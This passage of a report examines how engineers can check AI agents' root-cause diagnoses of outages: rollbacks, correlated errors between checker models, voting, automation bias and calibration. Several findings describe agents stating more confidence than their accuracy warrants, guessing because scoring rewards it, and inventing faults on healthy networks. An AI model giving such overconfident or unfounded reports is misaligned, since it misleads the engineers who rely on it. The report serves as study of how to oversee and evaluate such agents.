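The calculation concerns only whether the new version caused the outage. Even at 95%, she doesn't know which part of it is faulty.

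### When a restart clears the symptom

If the ticket seller's engineers had first restarted the booking service without changing the version, they would have seen the same ten-minute recovery and had less reason to blame the deployment.

They could also have watched the number of open connections, which starts to climb as soon as customers use the seat map, whereas purchases don't fail until the pool is full. After the rollback, they would have seen the leak continuing several minutes before purchases failed again. If responders can't observe an earlier effect of the fault, they should wait at least as long as it originally took to produce symptoms. In the first failure, the pool took about nine minutes to fill, so three minutes of working purchases was very weak evidence that the rollback had fixed the leak.

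Agents can also find a fix without understanding the fault. In the gene-network experiments, the models had to name the fault and then restore the network. All seven models restored more networks than they correctly diagnosed. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty networks but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. A model could often compensate for the fault by changing a different gene, much as extra database capacity can compensate for wasteful code. Gogleva and colleagues made the models commit to a diagnosis before attempting the repair, so that a successful repair couldn't influence it. Responders can do the same by saving the agent's claim and its predictions before they act.

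People sometimes have to restore service before they can remove the cause. In October 2025, DynamoDB, an AWS database service, became unreachable in one region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of a program that updates network addresses interfered with each other. One applied an outdated list, and the other deleted that list as obsolete, which left DynamoDB's entry empty. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 AM, and customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes. The flaw that let the programs interfere was still there, so AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

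### When a rollback fails after a harmful change

A change can start an outage that continues after engineers undo it. This happens in metastable failures, which are overloads that keep themselves going after their trigger is gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. SREGym includes metastable failures that no agent fully explained.

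They give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. Suppose a faulty deployment empties the cache. All 3,000 requests now reach the database, most of them time out, and the programs that sent them try again. A rollback restores the old code but not the contents of the cache, so the retries continue. An agent might wrongly conclude from the failed rollback that the deployment didn't cause the outage.

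Among the 21 cases with public reports, about 45% of the triggers were hidden bugs or mistakes by engineers, such as faulty deployments. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load, for example by turning requests away. After a faulty network change at AWS in 2011, engineers reversed the change, reduced load and added capacity, but the outage still lasted almost 67 hours.

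Part of the October 2025 outage followed the same pattern. After engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 AM, customers still couldn't launch new virtual machines. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its leases on them, which it has to renew regularly. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out, and each timeout added work to the queue. At 4:14, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 it had recovered all its leases. The address failure had started this whole sequence, but a responder at 3 AM could have ruled it out as the cause because repairing it hadn't let customers launch new machines.

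Ghosh and colleagues interpret a failed rollback as weakening only the claim that the change was the sole active mechanism, and that interpretation fits these cases. The parcel company's engineer can include this in her estimate. She earlier assumed a 0.1 chance that the test would fail even if the deployment was to blame. If she sees signs of a self-sustaining overload, she might raise that chance to 0.6. A failed test would then lower the probability that the deployment was to blame from 52% to 41%, instead of to 10%.

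She shouldn't make this adjustment every time. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by Amazon employees, describes metastable failures as rare and says that existing protections prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in public clouds. Signs of a metastable failure include a growing backlog, or a large share of retries while new customer requests are at a normal level. To test the deployment separately, engineers can reduce the load until the system recovers on the old version, then bring the load back gradually. They can then try the new version in a test system under similar conditions.

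### When two changes overlap

The ticket seller had two suspects, the deployment and the flag. Responders can learn more by undoing each change separately than by undoing both together:

| What is at fault | Undo only the deployment | Undo only the flag | Undo both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The deployment alone | Recovers | Still fails | Recovers |
| The flag alone | Still fails | Recovers | Recovers |
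| Either one is enough to cause the outage | Still fails | Still fails | Recovers |
| The outage needs both | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Neither | Still fails | Still fails | Still fails |

If an outage happens only when two changes are both present, two engineers could each undo a different one and both correctly report that their fix worked. If either change alone is enough to cause the outage, each engineer could undo one, see no improvement, and wrongly rule out a real cause.

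The ticket seller's engineers turned off the flag while the old version was still running, so they had tested the first and third columns but not the second. Their results fit a fault in the flag alone, but also a leak in both the seat map and the new version. Finding the seat map's leak that afternoon didn't rule out a second one. To rule it out, the team would have to deploy the new version again with the flag off and watch the connections.

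When nobody can undo overlapping changes separately, the way each one was rolled out may help identify the cause. Cloudflare describes two such changes that it made while protecting customers from a 2025 vulnerability in React, a tool for building web pages. It enlarged a memory buffer through a system that updates servers gradually, then turned off an internal testing tool through another system that doesn't stage its changes. Failures from the larger buffer should have spread as the rollout reached more servers, while failures from turning off the tool should have appeared across the network almost at once.

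### When the failed component has no logs

A search of a component's logs may find no errors because the component has crashed, but also because it is healthy, the system that collects its logs has failed, or the agent has misspelt the component's name.

Before an agent cites missing errors as a sign that a program was healthy, it should search for the program's routine log lines. This can rule out some other explanations for the missing errors. Most programs write such lines regularly, for example one for each completed request. If the lines continue through the outage, the program was running and its logs were arriving. If they stop, the agent should check whether the program was still running and whether logs from other programs on the same machine stopped too. If the search finds no routine lines even from the day before, the query itself is probably wrong.

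Even complete logs rule out only faults that would have left a message. In the case from Wang and colleagues in which a deliberate pause slowed a shop's product catalogue, the agent's search for errors found nothing relevant, even though the time within which the catalogue answered 90% of requests had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The pause was part of the code, so the program did not report it as an error. The empty search was evidence against a crash but not against slow code. The logs for the ticket seller's seat map might also have shown no errors, since a program can leave a connection open without logging anything.

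## What makes a check independent

If the ticket seller's engineer had asked a second language model to check the 09:58 report before she acted on it, the model would have read the same graphs, found them accurate and drawn the same conclusion, that the new version had exhausted the connection pool. This would have given her no new evidence, because neither the agent nor the second model had looked at the feature flags.

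A check is independent if it doesn't share the data, assumptions or model that could have caused errors in the original claim. Few checks are fully independent, so it helps to ask what a checker shares with the agent. If both rely on the same query results, the checker will also miss anything the agent didn't query. If both assume that only a deployment counts as a change, neither will consider a feature flag change. Two copies of the same model tend to misread a trace in the same way. Asking "Did the 09:10 deployment exhaust the pool?" also encourages the checker to look for support for that explanation, while "What began using up connections at 09:41?" leaves the cause open.

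| Checker | What it shares with the agent | What it can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same agent, reviewing its own answer | Data, assumptions, model and framing | A second reading |
| Another model that reads the report | Data, framing and some of the same habits | Different misreadings |
| Another model that starts from the alert and runs its own queries | The telemetry and some of the same habits | Evidence the agent didn't collect |
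| Several models voting | The same as for one other model | Disagreement, which is a warning |
| A fixed query | The telemetry | The same facts, whatever the agent suspects |
| An engineer who reads the report first | Data and framing | Knowledge that isn't in the telemetry |
| An engineer who looks at the data first | The telemetry | The same knowledge and a separate hypothesis |

### How shared mistakes weaken a check

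Imagine an agent that produces 100 diagnoses, 40 of them wrong. A checker accepts 90% of the 60 right ones, which is 54. The value of the check then depends on how many wrong ones it lets through:

| Wrong diagnoses the checker misses | Diagnoses it accepts | Share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, or 8 | 54 + 8 = 62 | 8 / 62 = 13% |
| 60%, or 24 | 54 + 24 = 78 | 24 / 78 = 31% |
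| 90%, or 36 | 54 + 36 = 90 | 36 / 90 = 40% |

Suppose an agent gets 40 of 100 diagnoses wrong, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones. If the checker misses 20% of the wrong diagnoses, the error rate among accepted diagnoses falls from 40% to 13%. If it shares the agent's blind spots and misses 60%, the error rate falls only to 31%. If it misses 90%, it accepts right and wrong diagnoses at the same rate, so the error rate stays at 40%. The checker may still appear to work because it rejects ten diagnoses.

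A team that chose its checker by how often it confirmed the agent's reports would end up with the least useful one.

### The same agent again

The simplest check is to have the agent review its own answer. Wang and colleagues tested this on Cloud-OpsBench by using GLM-5.1 throughout and changing the software around it. In the self-review version, the agent compared its draft diagnosis with the evidence it had collected, and could then investigate further and revise the diagnosis.

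| Software running GLM-5.1 | OnlineBoutique: correct / evidence closure / queries | TrainTicket: correct / evidence closure / queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple loop | 81% / 68% / 7.4 | 55% / 38% / 10.2 |
| Self-review | 84% / 68% / 7.4 | 57% / 36% / 11.7 |
| Codex | 86% / 83% / 11.9 | 67% / 81% / 16.9 |

Self-review raised accuracy by two or three percentage points, which could be chance, and didn't raise evidence closure on either application. Codex has no special review step in this comparison, but it investigated for longer, running at least 60% more queries than the simple loop under the same 50-query limit. On TrainTicket it also used fewer tokens per case than self-review (205,000 against 231,000).

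More queries don't always help. OpenCode, another coding agent, ran 22 queries per TrainTicket case but was less accurate than Codex and reached closure less often. Still, the comparison suggests that an agent with time to spare should collect missing evidence before rereading the evidence it already has.

A review may work better if the reviewer can't see the conversation that led to the answer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that were planted errors. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the same session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could be chance. A second review in the same session scored 21.7%,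 clearly below the review in a new session.

These results come from one author and were scored by a program that matched findings to errors mainly by location and keywords. They concern mistakes in documents and code, not diagnoses. Still, they give little reason to expect that clearing the conversation will help much, and some reason to avoid repeatedly asking the agent in the same session whether it is sure.

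Repeating the whole investigation doesn't help much either. The diagnosis pipeline that Su and colleagues tested misdiagnosed the same faults in every run. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that taking the majority answer from repeated runs raised accuracy by two percentage points at most. An early wrong step tends to commit an agent to a wrong line of investigation, and other runs often take the same step. Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning, because accuracy was higher on questions where runs agreed more.

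Ghosh and colleagues report that Diviner's review agent checks for conflicting findings and unresolved tests, and returns unsupported claims as questions for another round. This is stronger than asking a model to reconsider, because a returned question can lead to a new query. But the review agent judges the conclusion against evidence that Diviner has already recorded. In the ticket seller's case, it might have noticed that no observation connected the new version with the open connections, but it would have had no record of the flag change unless one of the workers had looked for it.

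Ghosh and colleagues don't measure the review agent's effect separately. Such a reviewer should improve groundedness most, but the replay study's results were mixed. When Diviner ran on Claude, its groundedness was not clearly different from plain Claude's, but in the configuration Meta uses in production, it was 11 percentage points higher.

### A second model

A second model's access to evidence can matter more than the choice of model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared language-model judges with and without the source documents behind the answers they judged. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good answers accepted and the share of bad answers rejected. Guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the documents scored 0.587, and the worst judge with them scored 0.775. A weaker model that can open the agent's query results may therefore be a better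 checker than a stronger model that reads only the agent's report.

Song also tested models from other developers as reviewers. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, together found 56.7% of the 150 planted errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair wasn't clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had a lower F1 score than Claude reviewing its own work.

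The reviewers from other developers sometimes objected to correct claims. In 136 cases, they said that features or tools connected with the model that wrote the work didn't exist. A checker without information about a company's newest database product could similarly object to a correct diagnosis.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

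p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the agent and its checker each accept 20% of false explanations. If their errors are unrelated, both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8%, where the first term is the rate expected by chance and the second is the addition from shared mistakes. The checker therefore accepts 9.8 / 20, or 49%, of the false explanations that the agent accepted, compared with 20% of false explanations in general.

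This can mislead a team that tests its checker on invented wrong diagnoses. The agent's own wrong diagnoses are a harder test, because they have already convinced a similar system. For the invented agent with 40 wrong diagnoses out of 100, the formula gives these results:

| Checker | Agent's wrong diagnoses it misses | Share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts 20% of false explanations, unrelated errors | 20% | 13% |
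| Accepts 20%, correlation 0.26 | 41% | 23% |
| Accepts 20%, correlation 0.36 | 49% | 27% |
| Accepts 10%, correlation 0.36 | 32% | 19% |

The two correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models on five sets of short claims, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. In the table, switching to a checker from another family lowers the final error rate from 27% to 23%. Halving the checker's error rate without changing the correlation lowers the final error rate to 19%.

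Their measurements show the same weak effect. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. These figures come from probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it treats a claim as true. With another type of probe, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). These results may not apply to diagnoses, because the claims tested were short and factual, but a team choosing a checker should consider its accuracy before considering who developed it.

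Gorbett and colleagues also use a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They separately show a model two statements, exactly one of which is true, and see whether it accepts both. An engineer could ask a checker whether the new version caused the outage and, in a separate session, whether something else did. She can disregard the checker if it says yes to both, though it may still be wrong if it doesn't. In cases where two models' written answers both accepted a false claim, this kind of contradiction exposed the error 30% to 78% of the time.

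### Hiding the first answer

A checker that has read the agent's conclusion may look only for reasons to agree with it. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) avoided this when it checked explanations of why a financial research agent had failed. Four models from three families each received the same 20 failed runs and the criteria the agent had missed, but not the original analysis. Under a rule written in advance, their explanations matched the original analysis in 75 of 80 comparisons. They agreed with it less about where in the run the agent had gone wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the same fault in 17 of 20 runs, but placed the decisive step within five steps of the original in only ten.

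The models' agreement is stronger evidence because they had not seen the first analysis. It still isn't proof, because they all read the same record of each run.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, a paper by driverless-vehicle researchers, applies the idea to causes suggested by the person who reports a fault. Their system removes any such suggestion from the ticket and shows it to only one of its analyst agents, which has to look for evidence for and against it. The other agents work in separate sessions and never see it. On 12 past incidents, the system included the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in ten, while a single agent with the same model and tools did so in eight. The median cost per incident was $8.69, against $0.94 for the single agent.

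Twelve incidents are too few to establish the difference, but two of them show why limiting who sees a theory is better than sharing it with everyone or discarding it. In one, the single agent followed the reporter's wrong theory. In another, the only fully correct hypothesis came from the analyst that had been told the reporter's theory.

The analysts all start from the same extracted timeline. They can run further queries, but they could all easily miss a signal that isn't in the timeline. The system also ranks a hypothesis higher if several analysts reach it, so a correct hypothesis that only one analyst found can rank lower.

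### Several models voting

The Kiro team, whose agent investigates alarms for a coding assistant, sends ambiguous judgement calls to models from three providers at the same time. Somarouthu writes that the team treats disagreement as a signal to gather more evidence, but doesn't report how often the models disagree or how often they are right when they agree.

Several measurements suggest that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. According to Song's summary, the study covered more than 350 models, and when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. In *Do Large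 Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. For k models with an average correlation r, the number of effective votes is:

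k / (1 + (k − 1) r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At the same correlation, a panel of three models would be worth 1.7 independent votes, and adding more models could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. The panel did not clearly beat its best member on any of the three sets of sentences. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old.

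Newer models still fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. On graduate-level science questions, shared failures were more common when models had to write an answer, as they usually do for a root-cause claim, than when they could pick one from a list. With written answers, every model in the pool was wrong on the same 12.7% of the questions.

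Using a different type of model may not make a check independent either. Jev, the model that chooses from supplied options in Su and colleagues' pipeline, works differently from an ordinary language model. But when *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev with language models as graders, the language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

Some evidence suggests that different models make mostly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether the work of research and coding agents met specified requirements. The models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research and 21% on coding. GPT-5.4 was often too strict on coding, for example treating optional conditions as requirements.

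Most of these errors would have shown up as disagreement, which supports Kiro's approach. But a 16% overlap can still be higher than chance would produce. If 16% is the share of two models' combined errors that both models made, two models with unrelated errors that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%.

An open-ended diagnosis can also be wrong in many ways, so two mistaken agents may well name different causes. They are most likely to agree on a wrong cause when an incident has one obvious but wrong candidate, such as a deployment shortly before the alert. Three models that name it may all be responding to the same coincidence. A team can therefore use a panel as Kiro does, to find cases that need more evidence, but shouldn't treat a unanimous answer as confirmation.

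### A fixed query

An agent's theory about an incident can't influence a query that engineers wrote beforehand. The ticket seller could keep a query that lists every deployment, flag change and configuration change in the two hours before an alert, and run it every time. At 09:52 the list would have included both the 09:10 deployment and the 09:40 flag change. It wouldn't have shown which one caused the incident, but an engineer would have known that the agent's report left out a possible cause.

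Fixed checks can also catch mistakes in the agent's queries. For example, some agents in Cloud-OpsBench tested the wrong port, which a script that reads the port from the service's configuration wouldn't do.

In one case from Su and colleagues' study, a program kept running out of memory. Its configuration allowed 256 mebibytes, but each new copy received only 16 because another part of Kubernetes was rewriting the limit. An ordinary program with no language model compared the two numbers and found the rule that matched. The pipeline diagnosed this fault correctly all five times.

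Such checks have their own blind spots, which come from the people who wrote them. If the ticket seller's list didn't include feature flags, the check would miss them in every incident. A fixed query also stops being independent once the agent uses it as its main source, since any gap in the query then affects both the diagnosis and the check. Engineers should review these queries after incidents that the queries failed to explain.

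### An engineer

People's errors seem to be less alike than models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Engineers also know things that no query returns. The ticket seller found the real cause because a colleague remembered the seat map.

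An engineer loses much of this advantage if the agent's answer shapes what she looks for. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, describes two kinds of mistakes that result from this bias, following wrong advice and overlooking problems the machine didn't report. On call, an engineer might roll back the wrong deployment, or never check the flags because the report didn't mention them.

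There seems to be no published controlled study of automation bias among engineers responding to outages. The nearest evidence comes from other fields. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer on whether the share was above 25% to match the AI's. They went from wrong to right in 29 of these cases and from right to wrong in 38.

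Automation bias occurred in 7% of the 560 assessments. The rate must be higher among those where the AI was wrong, since the total includes cases where its advice was right. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger, which is a bad sign for on-call work.

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. An engineer can prolong an outage by dismissing a correct diagnosis as well as by accepting a wrong one.

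Automation bias may also be weaker among professionals than many experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their normal work found much weaker bias or none. On-call engineers are experts with a strong interest in the result, but diagnosing an unfamiliar fault in the middle of the night differs from normal work.

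Security work is a closer comparison because analysts also investigate alerts under pressure. *ContextBuddy* (2025) is an assistant that suggests relevant context for an alert. In a user study, non-experts using it classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time. The assistant mainly pointed people to information worth looking at, so they made more of the judgement themselves than they would if given a finished diagnosis.

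*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI companion in a working security centre, warns that the analysts weren't independent judges of the companion's accuracy because its reasoning had influenced them. The paper suggests having other analysts redo some of the tickets. The same warning applies to a team that measures its investigating agent by how often engineers approve its reports.

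Experts who judge independently may still disagree. In the driverless-vehicle study, two engineers compared the system's top three hypotheses with the known fix for each of the 12 incidents. One accepted a hypothesis in nine cases and the other in four.

### Looking before reading

An engineer can partly protect her judgement by forming a view before she reads the agent's conclusion. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide first. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first, but still gave up correct ones in 38 cases.

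The view doesn't have to be a full diagnosis. The ticket seller's engineer could have looked at the graph of open connections for two minutes and written down that something began at about 09:41. When she then read that a deployment at 09:10 was to blame, she would have had a reason to ask why the problem started half an hour later. If she had read the report first, she might have looked at the same graph and noticed only that the pool was full, which matched the report.

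*Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Two paragraphs of fluent reasoning may therefore do more harm than good, while a link that reruns the decisive query gives the engineer something she can check in seconds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly influence how they use it later. An engineer who sees the agent solve five easy incidents in her first week may check the sixth less carefully.

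### Losing practice

An engineer can check a diagnosis only if she could have made one herself. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that routine incidents are where responders safely learn how their systems behave and fail. If agents handle these incidents, engineers will face the hardest ones with less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among industrial operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation took over their routine work but left them responsible for abnormal situations, so they needed more training than before.

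Kalache predicts that average resolution times will fall but that complex incidents will take much longer to resolve. He offers no data for this, and he works for Rootly, which has helped develop incident simulations. The best-known measurement comes from a study of doctors who used AI to find growths in the bowel, cited in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them* (Elizabeth, 2026). After a period of working with AI, their detection rate without it fell from 28% to 22%. The study compared the doctors before and after, so something else that changed in the meantime could explain part of the fall.

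Elizabeth, who writes for the monitoring company SigNoz, points out that people may not notice they are losing the skill because the tools make them feel more productive. She also worries that new engineers may never acquire it. A team with several experienced responders could approve reports for years before anyone found out that the newer members couldn't have produced one.

Airlines deal with a similar problem by making pilots rehearse rare failures. Kalache notes that US captains must complete training or a proficiency check every six months, and recommends regular incident simulations for engineers. He thinks watching an agent explain its steps is no substitute. Bainbridge also recommended regular hands-on work. On-call teams could arrange this by having engineers diagnose some low-risk incidents before they open the agent's report. This would keep up the engineers' skills and give the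 team diagnoses that the agent hadn't influenced.

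## What an agent's stated confidence and past record show

Suppose the 09:58 report had ended with "confidence: 95%". The ticket seller's engineer might have taken this as a reason to start the rollback at once. Whether she should have depends on how often the agent had been right when it stated 95% before, which her team can measure.

### Stated confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove correct. When a well-calibrated agent states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. A team can check this by grouping past claims by stated confidence and counting the correct ones. An invented agent with 100 past claims might have this record:

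| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Observed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 80% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The agent is overconfident at every level, by 25, 25 and 10 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its share of the claims gives the expected calibration error, the usual summary measure:

0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 22 points, or 0.22

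The stated figures still help rank claims, because the agent was right more often when it stated 95%. The team could read "95%" as "about 70%", although with only 40 claims the true figure could be anywhere from 55% to 82%. Good calibration alone isn't enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent that always states its average accuracy, which here would be 60%, is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint about which claims to doubt.

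Early work on cloud incidents showed that a team can correct overconfidence. In *PACE-LM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose causes for incidents at an unnamed company, and 43.4% of the causes were correct. GPT-4 then read similar past incidents, judged whether they contained enough evidence to assess the proposed cause, and rated the cause. Converting the rating directly into a percentage gave a calibration error of 0.261. Combining the two judgements and adjusting them using incidents with known causes lowered the error to 0.082 on new incidents. However, GPT-4 also decided which proposed causes counted as correct, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4 agreeing with itself.

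Newer agents are still overconfident when they state their own confidence as a number. In tests from June 2026, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence exceeded the success rate with all three methods tested. The paper suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. The scores were useful for ranking, but they needed a correction like the one above before they could be used as probabilities.

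In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) describe a diagnostic assistant for Kubernetes that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They removed the model's own confidence score from an early version because it was uncalibrated and changed between runs of the same incident. A fixed rule now sets the confidence label, based on the share of the agent's queries that succeeded and how many kinds of background material it had, such as troubleshooting guides and past incidents. If every query succeeds, the label is "High" or "Very High".

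This label describes how smoothly the investigation ran. An agent could have earned "Very High" for blaming the deployment because all its queries succeeded, even if it never looked at the ticket seller's feature flags. When Senja and colleagues interviewed six on-call engineers, two found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One feared that a high label shown too early would mislead the team. Several suggested that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower the label, but that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports.

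### Declining to name a cause

Abstaining, or reporting that the evidence doesn't support any cause, is a separate skill from calibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that a model may express low confidence and still answer, because it tends to respond rather than ask for more information. An answer like "Probably the deployment, 30% confident" still gives a tired engineer a cause to investigate.

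The usual way of scoring agents encourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, an agent with a 30% chance of being right gains an average of 0.3 points by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Ghosh and colleagues, citing research by Kalai and colleagues in *Nature*, say that common training methods and benchmarks can reward such guessing.

A team can remove the incentive by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs c points and the agent's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays only above 50%, and with three points, only above 75%. The penalty can reverse the ranking of two agents:

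| Agent, over 100 incidents | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score without penalty | Score with a one-point penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always names a cause | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45 | −10 |
| Abstains when unsure | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The cautious agent is right about 67% of the time when it names a cause, compared with 45% for the other agent. Its record should still include its 40 abstentions, since an agent could avoid every error by never answering.

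Microsoft's CoreSec, a rule-based system without a language model, diagnoses network incidents in the Azure cloud and abstains when required evidence is missing or conflicting. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) reports that CoreSec has processed more than 700,000 incidents in three years. An earlier system added up scores from different data sources, always blamed the component with the highest total, and was wrong in 18% to 22% of incidents. CoreSec's rate of wrong attributions is below 1%, and its abstention rate fell from 10% to 1.5% as engineers added data sources. Gaikwad and Pandey count every abstention as a miss.

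About 60% of the abstentions happened because recent telemetry was missing, and 39% because signals conflicted. In each case, the on-call engineer gets a list of the missing data and the components that showed partial signs of trouble. According to Gaikwad and Pandey, operators say they want this at three in the morning, because a confident wrong answer takes them twenty minutes to disprove.

An agent may report a fault when nothing is broken. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents false trouble reports about 72 healthy computer networks. Claude Code reported a fault in 11% of the runs it completed, an agent running on GPT-5 in 16%, and SADE, a specialised agent, in 24%. Claude Code and SADE both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents usually disproved the reported symptom but then kept looking until they found something harmless but unusual to blame.

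SADE's written playbooks for different kinds of fault gave it more things to blame. Its reasoning on the healthy networks was also the best supported of the three, so a responder couldn't have spotted the problem from its citations. Making tickets vaguer by removing addresses and device names raised the average rate of false diagnoses from 35% to 47%. The agents averaged 0.93 out of 1 on tickets that accurately described real faults, so a team that tests only on real faults would miss this weakness.

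### Testing an agent on a team's own incidents

Published scores come from other companies' systems and faults. To measure an agent on its own incidents, a team can run it in parallel with the normal response. The agent receives every alert, including false alarms, and queries the live systems, but nobody handling the incident sees its report. After the post-incident review, the team compares the report with the confirmed cause. It should also record when each report arrived, because a correct diagnosis is of little use once responders have mitigated the incident.

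A parallel run tests the agent under real conditions, with missing permissions, slow tools and unrelated noise. But a team with three serious incidents a month would need almost seven months to collect 20.

Replay is faster. The team runs the agent on past incidents with only the information available at the time. Ghosh and colleagues describe what this requires:

| | Material | Example from the ticket seller |
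| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve | The original alert, saved tool responses, and the versions then in use of the model, diagnostic instructions, incident history, tools, configuration and automated judge | The 09:52 alert and that morning's connection metrics |
| Withhold | The post-incident report, the reviewed cause, later discussion and other agents' analyses | The message in which a colleague remembered the seat map |
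| Can't reproduce | Data that nobody saved, live permissions, limits on query rates, delays, and timing between systems | The flag history, if nobody saved it and it has expired |

A team can compare two models by changing the model and keeping everything else the same. Ghosh and colleagues use replay for such comparisons, not to recreate an incident exactly.

An agent replaying a past incident can find the answer in the incident history. If the ticket seller replayed its outage with today's history, the agent could find the report that lists the seat map as the cause. Diviner therefore searches a copy of the history from before the incident. Saved tool responses can also hint at the cause, because they come from the investigation that found it. If the only saved query about feature flags concerns the seat map, the agent has a much easier search than the original responders.

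One run per incident isn't enough to show how consistent an agent is. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) found that repeated diagnoses of the same Kubernetes fault sometimes differed even with the model's random word choice turned off. The logs available at the time of analysis depended on when programs had restarted. In tests by Tseng and colleagues, scores for 8% of agent-scenario pairs changed by at least half the scoring scale between attempts. Repeated runs can reveal this variation, but they don't count as additional incidents.

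### Grading the results

A team should write down what counts as correct before it reads the agent's reports. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), like other benchmarks with fixed labels, gives no credit to an agent that names the right cause but words it differently from the label. A language-model judge can handle different wording, but the team has to check its judgments against people's.

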